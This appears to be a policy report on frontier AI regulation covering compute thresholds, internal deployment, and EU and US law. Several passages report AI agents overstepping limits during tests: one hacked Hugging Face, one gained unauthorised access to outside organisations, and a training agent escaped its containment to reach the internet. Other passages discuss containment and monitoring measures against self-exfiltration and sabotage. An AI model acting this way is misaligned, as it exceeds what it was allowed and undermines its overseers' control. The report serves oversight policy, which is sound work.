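METR's chart plots loss against release dates, so the figures do not establish that compute, rather than better methods, caused the improvement. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly, so something else must have changed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and much more compute at once. A FLOP count would include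 the extra compute but not the research. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the training compute of each of the 13 models.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. OpenAI's loss changed sharply in 2026, but two general indices of capability show no clear matching change. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

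### Why compute is still useful as a first filter

A regulator can learn a model's training compute early. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether the model will exceed a compute threshold. A capability test comes later, and the developer can train the model to do badly on it.

Outsiders can also check a compute figure fairly well. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on hardware and estimates based on model size differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. A difference of more than a factor of ten between a company's two estimates would be evidence of false reporting. Regulators could also compare the estimates with electricity use or records from cloud companies.

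These checks have gaps. A company could invent two figures that agree. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is sensible, but a regulator should not assume that the developer of such a model has lied. The reported figure may be correct and the proxy may have failed, in which case the regulator should include the model when calculating the hit rate.

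The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base thresholds on, partly because small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept that this happens but reply that the Commission can designate a small model individually. This answers the objection only if somebody is looking for such models, and individual designation can make up for a threshold's low hit rate without raising it.

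The strongest argument for compute is that large training runs will probably continue to produce many of the most capable models, as Ord and Epoch AI both expect. A first filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, so low precision is acceptable if that look is quick and easy. In the EU, however, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the full set of duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise, so each unnecessary classification imposes a greater burden than it would under a true filter.

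### Trying 10^26 on the models of 2025

Epoch AI's list allows a rough test of the higher threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended. Of the 33 models above 10^25, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Eight others, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered between two and ten of the models on the list, while the aim was to cover 10 to 20.

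The higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, would probably also have missed some of the best models. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26, and the higher threshold would have excluded the most capable model of August 2025. As in market B, the lower threshold covered too many models and the higher one would have left out an important one.

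The number of models above 10^26 has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above it by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for 2027. On the central projection, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered the intended number of models for less than a year, and even then they might not have been the models it should catch.

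If the aim is to find 10 to 20 models, the evidence that 10^25 is the wrong number is strong, because 33 is too many however capable those models are. The evidence that compute is the wrong measure is weaker. The clearest cases, o1, o3 and GPT-5, all come from one company over about a year, when reasoning training took unusually little compute. But if such cases continue, changing the number will not be enough. In its essay with Google DeepMind's team, Epoch AI says regulators could deal with more efficient pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time, but that this probably won't work when developers improve capability through new kinds of training whose effects nobody can yet predict from a FLOP count.

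Public data can't show whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI inferred the compute of many models from their benchmark scores, which makes the test circular. The Commission can instead require compute figures from providers above the threshold, test their models, and then do the same for a sample of models between 10^24 and 10^25. If almost none of the sample matched the leading models, the Commission could raise the threshold with some confidence. If several did, raising it would make the rule worse.

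## Testing whether release is still the right moment to intervene

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. Legislators have mostly decided when the law's duties begin by assuming that a model becomes dangerous once people outside the company can use it. By 2026, however, companies were using their best models weeks or months before release, and a few models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

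### What AI laws took from product law

Product safety laws usually apply when a company puts a product on the market. This makes sense for a toaster, because a faulty one can hurt few people before it goes on sale. Once it is on sale, inspectors have a finished object to examine and a seller to hold responsible. Customers, journalists and competitors then help find faults that inspectors missed.

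Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws inherited the practice of intervening at release, along with its assumptions. Legislators treated development and deployment as separate phases and expected risk to come mainly from outside use. A regulator can test two factual claims behind this practice: that serious effects come from outside users, and that a model does little before release.

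Legislators could have followed the example of nuclear or drug regulation, where oversight starts early because the work can do harm before anything is sold. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must send the FDA detailed plans for their clinical trials before and during testing.

### Harm without an outside user

An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity test. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. Duties that begin at release would never have applied to it. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It too was being tested,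 and neither incident needed an outside user.

Employees could also cause harm. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with almost any request because they lack the usual safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone inside the company could misuse such a version or help a foreign government steal it.

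The incidents disprove the claim that serious effects come only from outside users, but they are too few to show whether a model is more dangerous before or after release. Release does add risks, because the number and variety of users rise suddenly and some of them will try to make the model do harm. Rules against misuse by the public can therefore still reasonably start at release.

### What models do before release

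Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The period before general release could therefore have lasted indefinitely.

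Companies have used other models internally for different lengths of time before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that outside testers had the model for three weeks before release, so OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. Delaney and colleagues think these periods of internal use have become shorter, but companies often don't publish the dates.

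Companies use models for real work before releasing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code, although some of that work may have come from models already on sale. At OpenAI, a model that staff use before release can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than the public can use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

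Developers use some unreleased models to write training code or generate training data for the next model, and faults can pass this way to a successor that millions of people will use. Delaney and colleagues worry about deliberate sabotage by such a model, which would be hard to detect. An ordinary error could spread in the same way.

The evidence against this second assumption is stronger than that against the first, because it comes from companies' descriptions of their normal work. A law that applies only from release misses a period when the model may have more access to sensitive systems, and fewer restrictions, than at any later time.

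### Gaps in scope, timing and information

Kwon and Casper examined the rules that the EU, California and New York had adopted by January 2026, along with a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps.

The scope of the rules is often unclear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it deploys a frontier model or uses one "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the number of hours it runs or how much the company depends on its work. The Senate bill is clearer but narrower. It defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying models that break the rules could not affect a model that stays inside the company.

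Many rules also assume that a company assesses a finished product once, or at fixed intervals. Internal models can change continuously because no customer needs a stable version. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, even if the company had judged each change too small to report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties reassessment to changes in compute, tools and permissions, which suits such models better than a fixed schedule. But the company still judges whether a change is large enough to require reassessment.

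Regulators also know much less than developers do. Internal use produces none of the complaints, news coverage and independent tests that follow a public release. Officials may therefore need information about a model to establish that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand that information until they have done so. The Senate bill would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would need to know the model existed before they could ask.

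The Hugging Face case both supports and qualifies this last point. The Commission's powers were useful once it knew about the incident, because it could ask detailed questions, but it learned of the incident from OpenAI's disclosure.

### What SB 53, RAISE and the EU code require

All of these rules address internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, have nearly identical provisions on it. The EU code explains how providers can comply with the AI Act and applies only to companies that sign it.

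| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Publish how the company handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | Same | Write a general description of safety and security processes, covering the model's whole life |
| Regular report | Send the state a confidential summary of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Send the AI Office a detailed report when placing a model on the market |
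| Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

New York also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. This helps officials find the companies, but not the models they hold internally. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

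The two state laws set no minimum standard for the plan. A company must describe how it manages the risk and then do what it described, so a company with a weak plan could comply fully. The state also receives summaries instead of the underlying test results. Under these duties, a regulator would learn that a company has considered internal use but would have little basis for deciding whether its safeguards are adequate.

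The EU code asks for more detail. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company must also protect against models that try to copy themselves out of its systems or commit sabotage. But regulators may see only the general description of processes for a model that never leaves the company, because the detailed report is due when the model goes on the market. An important legal question is therefore whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market.

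### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the Act covers most internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four routes by which the Act could apply:

- A developer puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.
- A developer makes a system available for business use in the EU, including use in its own business.
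- A developer based in the EU, or a foreign developer's staff there, uses the system.
- The system runs abroad but people in the EU use its output.

All four concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models. Apollo Research argues that these duties can cover models used only internally, even though the Act's article on scope mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Under Recital 97 of the preamble, which Apollo Research cites, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always do this with models their staff use, because a model needs tools and permissions to be much help.

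This reading is plausible, and the Commission's FAQ supports it by counting some purely internal uses as placing on the market. However, a recital can help interpret a law but cannot impose a duty by itself, so a court could still prefer the narrower reading.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow. It would cover, for example, a model that a laboratory builds only to study how deception arises. A model that helps a company develop its next product would not qualify, since the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

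The scope of Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is disputed. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Under a broad reading, everything a company does with an unreleased model is research or testing, so the Act does not apply until release. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending when internal deployment begins, because "put into service" includes a company's own use.

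The 2026 incidents are hard to classify under either reading. Even Apollo's interpretation exempts testing before any deployment, and the July incident occurred during a test of an unreleased research model. Unless OpenAI was already using the model elsewhere in the company, Article 2(8) seems to exempt that test. The exemption would be harder to claim for a test on a model already on sale, because its wording covers only activity before that point.

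The Commission has begun to examine the question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin report that both companies voluntarily gave it documents, but that its AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring how models are used.

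*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Lawyers had disputed this in October because both incidents happened during tests.

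The EU code gives the Commission's argument some support, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it cannot settle whether the Act covers a model under test. If the broad reading of Article 2(8) prevails, a company could avoid the Act for as long as it described its internal use as testing.

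### OpenAI's review before staff use

OpenAI has adopted an earlier checkpoint than most laws require. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it does not think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors everything they produce. Staff who want to use a model for ordinary work must first move it out of this environment, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before the move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether its misbehaviour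 would be easy to detect. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model would have acted.

An incident in September shows why the research stage needs its own safeguards. An agent that OpenAI was training found a limited way onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now use a central control to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Reporting such an incident to a regulator 72 hours or 15 days later could help prevent others, but it would be too late to stop the incident itself.

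OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider has to give approval before staff can use a model. The policy is stronger evidence that earlier review is feasible than that voluntary review is enough.

### Objections to acting earlier

Researchers try many things that never become products, and a duty to document each experiment could discourage useful work. Kwon and Casper accept that the line between research and operation is hard to draw, since a model that helps design its successor falls under both. They reply that companies already have suitable safeguards for the models they sell and could apply them to the models they use internally.

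Regulators can also limit the paperwork. Delaney and colleagues would generally confine reports to a company's most capable or riskiest internal model and use one format for California, New York and the EU. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies base their public disclosures on the confidential reports they already have to write. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document on how its practices align with both SB 53 and the EU code. These proposals suit large companies with compliance staff, but a university laboratory would need an exemption or a threshold high enough to exclude it.

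Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and details of an unreleased model could help competitors. A government database of such details would also attract spies. But banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give regulators confidential information under legal protection. Delaney and colleagues would put information about defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a public version to evade them.

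However, confidential reports are hard to verify, because a regulator that receives only a summary cannot tell whether the company left out its most worrying results. One solution is to send experts to the company, so that its secrets don't have to go to the government. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment. METR has also assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report.

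These projects show that outsiders can inspect internal models without making the companies' secrets public. But they are voluntary, so a company with something to hide could refuse to take part. A regulator would need the power to require access and the staff to interpret what it found. It would still depend partly on whistleblowers to learn about models that a company had not disclosed.

A different objection is that checks before release can do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that they widen the gap between the models a company can use and those available to everyone else. This leaves the public less time to understand new abilities and concentrates power in the company. An unreleased model may also be helping to build a more capable successor, and if its aims are wrong, it could pass them on before any public check takes place. The post lists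 the AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE among the rules that could have this effect.

Whether a check widens the gap between a company's staff and the public depends on when it happens. Suppose it takes 60 days. If staff can use the model immediately while the public waits, the company has a 60-day lead. If staff must wait too, both groups can start on day 60 and the check adds nothing to the gap. The post similarly recommends against delaying release unless governments or companies also slow development and internal use. Its argument is therefore an objection to release-based oversight more than to earlier intervention.

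The post also gives reasons for delay. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon may be safer if only a few people have it for a while, and a public release lets competitors use or copy the model to speed up their own research. Its author is far from confident about whether these reasons outweigh the ones against delay. Moving the whole check earlier also has a drawback. OpenAI watches how a model behaves in its employees' real work before deciding whether to release it, and would lose that evidence if staff and the public got the model on the same day.

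### Choosing an earlier trigger

Regulators can test each alternative trigger by checking whether it would have applied early enough to address the July incident, since one that came too late would fail to cover a known danger.

| Trigger | What officials could know by then | Would it have applied before the July incident? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The planned scale of training and the security arrangements | Yes | Covers many runs that produce nothing dangerous |
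| First internal use | Results of tests during research | Probably not, if testing does not count as use | A company can describe use as testing |
| Capability finding | Evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Only if an earlier test had found the ability | The model may cause harm during the test itself |
| Release | Full test results and experience from staff use | No | Never applies to a model the company keeps |

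A rule that starts with training would need a way to exempt small projects, probably a compute threshold, with the weaknesses already described. Training also has natural review points after it begins. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company's support for such a rule doesn't prove that it would work, but it weakens the claim that documentation during training would be impossibly burdensome.

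A rule triggered by a capability finding tracks danger more closely than one triggered by a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach that level in cybersecurity. The company disclosed at the same time that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. However, the framework had been in place for over a year when the July incident occurred. Someone has to test for a dangerous ability before a finding can trigger safeguards, and in July the harm began during testing.

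Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does instead of what its developer calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These triggers would be more precise than "extensive" use, but officials would have to depend on the company's account of how it uses the model. Officials could instead use total inference compute, which is easier to measure and harder to manipulate but may not follow risk closely.

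OpenAI's stages suggest a definition that is easier to check. First internal use could mean the first time a model runs outside its isolated research environment with access to the internet, company messages or source code. An outside assessor could confirm the date from permission records.

That definition works only if the isolation holds, and it failed in July. Duties to contain and monitor a model therefore need to begin with training, when officials know little about its abilities but can already inspect the barriers around it. A review of the model's behaviour can wait until staff are about to use it, because useful test results will exist by then. Protections against misuse by the public can still start at release.

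## Deciding whether to adjust, supplement, replace or repeal

When testing shows that a rule's assumption is false, the regulator has to decide whether to adjust, supplement, replace or repeal the rule. The choice depends on what the rule is for, what could replace it and how much harm its errors do, so the same failure can justify raising a numerical threshold in one case and repealing the rule in another.

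### Five questions in order

1. Does the purpose still stand? If the danger has gone, or no rule of this kind could reduce it, the regulator should repeal the rule. The computer export controls arguably reached that point once buyers could build clusters.
2. In which direction does the rule err? It may cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or do both.
3. Would a new number cure the error, and for how long? If the rule errs in both directions, no number is likely to work.
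4. Can officials measure a better trigger? If not, they may have to keep the old one and add to it.
5. What protection would lapse in the meantime? The old rule should normally stay in force until its replacement works.

Officials who start with the number can spend years updating a measure they should have dropped, as the Commerce Department did with MTOPS.

The answer to the third question also depends on how long the change takes. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase in a compute threshold lasts about 18 months, so if the regulator takes a year to adopt it, it will be useful for only about six months. A legal commentary on JD Supra cites a projection that over 200 models will exceed California's threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2030, so that threshold won't last long either.

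Changing the threshold also doesn't help if the quantity it measures becomes hard to define. Some future models may keep learning while people use them. California's definition of a frontier model, reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A model that kept learning could cross 10^26 operations through ordinary use, and officials would have to decide how much of that computation was training.

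### Comparing replacement triggers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend judging a trigger by when officials can determine it, how easily they can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. They cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. A trigger's numerical threshold should also remain suitable over time. The ratings below are rough judgements.

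| Trigger | Known before training? | Hard to evade? | Cheap to check? | Does the number last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly | Fairly | No |
| Company's AI spending | Yes | Yes, if affiliates count together | Yes | Longer than compute |
| Capability tests | No | Only if outsiders run them | No | Yes, for a fixed ability |
| Number of users | No | Fairly | Yes, with providers' records | Unclear |
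| Use of inference | No | No, for open-weight models | Varies | Unclear |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for a company-based trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, and think legislators without technical training could understand this kind of trigger more easily. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly, but regulates drugs one product at a time.

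A company-based rule can also address dangers that no single model creates. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Because the company could report on all its models at regular intervals, officials would not need to define a "new" model.

Spending is fairly easy to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates a related measure, the share of research spending that goes on compute, as highly feasible because companies already track such costs for budgets and taxes. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law have long had tests for treating related companies as one. It might also reclassify the spending in its accounts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, tries to prevent this by counting development costs regardless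 of how a company records them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The best objection to a trigger based on AI spending is that a cheap model can be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who propose such a trigger, concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also warn against general measures of company size such as head count, by which even OpenAI may look small. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only AI spending, so it would not cover a huge retailer that was only experimenting with AI. The dollar threshold will also need updating as AI budgets grow.

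Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds to trigger stronger safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A regulator can reduce this problem by using compute or spending to decide which companies must undergo testing, and the test results to decide which have heavier duties. It would still need tests it could trust, and it would get the results late.

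The number of users is another option, and the AI Act already mentions it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it, and the Commission can take this into account when it designates models individually. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Each month, providers would report how many users had sent a model more than a set number of requests, and officials would add up the figures across providers. The researchers expect that hundreds of providers would have to report, but that the trigger itself would be in the millions of users.

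They reject download counts and press coverage because these measure popularity more than use. They also reject surveys because people often don't know which model they are using. Even providers' records have gaps. One customer account may belong to an app with thousands of users, so the app's operator would have to report as well.

Röttger and colleagues raise the strongest objection to their own proposal, which is that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. Reach matters for harms such as political bias, which a mediocre model can spread if enough people use it. But an unreleased model has no outside users, however dangerous it is. Reach could therefore support a rule with a different purpose, but it can't replace compute in a rule about dangerous capabilities. They also propose that officials collect the data for several months before setting the threshold, which would suit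 any new trigger.

Regulators could also regulate inference, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who run powerful models. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable government that ran the model itself. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, beyond any cloud company's control. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy. These duties could supplement a rule on training, but they work only if companies cooperate.

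### Combining triggers

When American legislators combine triggers, they mostly require a developer to meet all of them. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act combines the same compute figure with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months, and it has a higher tier for the largest companies.

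Requiring a model to meet both conditions covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose a compute threshold catches 60% of dangerous models, a spending threshold catches 80%, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that requires both catches 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. A rule that requires either one catches 1 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 92%, but also covers more harmless models. A regulator should therefore require both when the existing rule covers too many harmless models, and either one when it misses too many dangerous ones.

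Regulators should also be able to both raise and lower thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says in its summary of the FRONTIER Act that a Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them, which the official would need if small developers began to build dangerous models.

### Adding up the costs of each response

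An example with invented numbers can show when each response is best. Market B, from the earlier comparison of thresholds, has 200 models, 20 of them dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses eight of the dangerous ones. The duties cost $1 million a year for each model covered. A capability test costs $100,000 per model, finds three in four dangerous models and wrongly flags about 3% of the others.

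The expected annual cost of missing a model is the damage it might do, multiplied by how much the duties would have reduced the chance of that damage in a year. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, according to BillTrack50. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill by Anthropic uses similar figures. If the loss is $1 billion and the duties reduce its annual probability by one percentage point, each missed model has an expected cost of $10 million a year.

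The last four columns give the total annual cost in millions of dollars, including duties, testing and misses.

| Response | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Miss costs $2m | $5m | $10m | $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Raise to 10^26 | 22 | 13 | 48 | 87 | 152 | 282 |
| Keep 10^25 | 60 | 8 | 76 | 100 | 140 | 220 |
| Lower to 10^24 | 150 | 2 | 154 | 160 | 170 | 190 |
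| Keep 10^25 and test the models below it | 70 | 2 | 88 | 94 | 104 | 124 |
| Replace compute with testing of every model | 20 | 5 | 50 | 65 | 90 | 140 |

If a miss costs $2 million, repeal is cheapest. At $5 million or $10 million, the regulator should replace the compute threshold with testing. At $20 million, it should keep the threshold and test the smaller models as well.

Without a usable test, regulators can only repeal the compute threshold, raise it, keep it or lower it. The best choice moves through those options in that order as the harm from missing a dangerous model increases. Any of the four could therefore be a reasonable response to the same evidence about compute.

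The quality of the test matters just as much. If it found only one in four dangerous models, replacing compute would cost $30 million plus 15 times the cost of a miss. Raising the threshold would cost $22 million plus 13 times the cost of a miss, so it would always be cheaper.

A regulator could also lighten the duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules. In the example, keeping the 10^25 threshold is better than raising it if missing a dangerous model costs more than $7.6 million. If the duties cost $200,000 per model instead of $1 million, that figure falls to about $1.5 million, so it makes sense to tolerate many more unnecessary classifications. However, lighter duties may also prevent less harm, which would reduce the benefit of catching a dangerous model.

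Officials have limited time, so covering one model can affect how well they supervise another, which the example doesn't account for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns that badly chosen thresholds can encourage auditors to "churn out" poor audits. Covering more models could therefore make the rule less effective for all of them.

Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely, and the loss could be far more than $1 billion, but the regulator can decide without an exact cost per miss. With the better test, replacement is cheapest for any cost per miss between about $2.7 million and $14.7 million. If every plausible estimate is in that range, officials can agree on replacement even if they disagree about the risk.

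### Dropping a rule too early or too late

Switching rules too early or too late also adds costs. Suppose a miss costs $10 million and the regulator has decided to replace its compute rule with testing. If it repeals the compute rule a year before the tests are ready, that year costs $200 million instead of $140 million, an extra $60 million. If it keeps the compute rule for a year after the tests are ready, that year costs $140 million instead of $90 million, an extra $50 million. If a miss costs $20 million, repealing a year early adds $180 million and repealing a year late adds $80 million.

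If each miss costs $2 million, however, a year without the rule would save $36 million. So keeping an old rule "to be safe" is expensive if the danger was small to begin with.

Early repeal can also be harder to reverse, because companies stop collecting the data, trained staff move to other work, and the regulator loses the records it would need to notice a mistake. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments which think transformative AI is possible should make radical efforts to keep their options open. One modest way to do this is to end the costly duties first and keep a short reporting requirement while officials check the result.

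### Who calls a rule outdated

Companies have a reason to call a burdensome rule outdated. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on social media whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He was criticising Anthropic's draft bill, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the leading models and that compliance costs could favour richer laboratories over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

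If the bill is meant to cover only the most advanced models, this is a strong argument for a higher number. The argument is much weaker if the bill is meant to prevent a particular harm, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when better ones appear. Sacks's figures don't show which aim the bill should have. A large developer may benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals, and those rivals benefit from avoiding them, but these motives don't show which aim is right either.

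Officials should ask anyone who calls a rule outdated to name the assumption that has failed, provide evidence and suggest a better trigger. The suggested trigger is especially useful for judging whether the objection is sincere, because a company that objects to a compute trigger on technical grounds should be willing to accept a replacement that still covers its own models. Officials also need to check the evidence themselves, as GAO did with the industry forecast behind the 2002 computer limit.

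Agencies can be biased toward keeping a rule, because their staff know how to run it and may lose influence without it. An agency can make a poor threshold look successful by counting the notifications processed instead of the dangerous models found. Independent experts should therefore estimate the threshold's hit rate and precision.

### Reasons to keep an imperfect rule

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that thresholds are imperfect in every field and governments use them anyway. Most risks increase gradually, so any cut-off will treat some similar cases differently. These errors justify changing a threshold only if the regulator has a better alternative, which in the example above depended on a reliable test.

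Predictability is another reason to keep a rule. According to Caputo (2025), the assumption that larger training runs produce better models let regulators identify the companies that were scaling up by tracking their resources, roughly predict the next advance, and prepare for it. Regulators could also keep the burden on large companies that could afford it, and companies could plan for their legal duties before training began.

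But Caputo also saw increasing evidence that pre-training was losing its central role. When a compute threshold no longer helps officials predict what the next model can do, it can still let a company predict its legal duties. Keeping the threshold for that reason is reasonable if officials have another way to find dangerous models below it, such as the Commission's power to designate them individually. If they lack one or don't use it, predictability mostly benefits the developers whose models the rule misses.

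## Legal routes for changing or ending a rule

A regulator's legal power to respond to a failed assumption depends largely on where the assumption is written. An agency can rewrite its own guidance within months, but if a number is in a statute, the agency may have to wait for legislators to vote. The faster routes usually allow only smaller changes.

### Changing the EU AI Act

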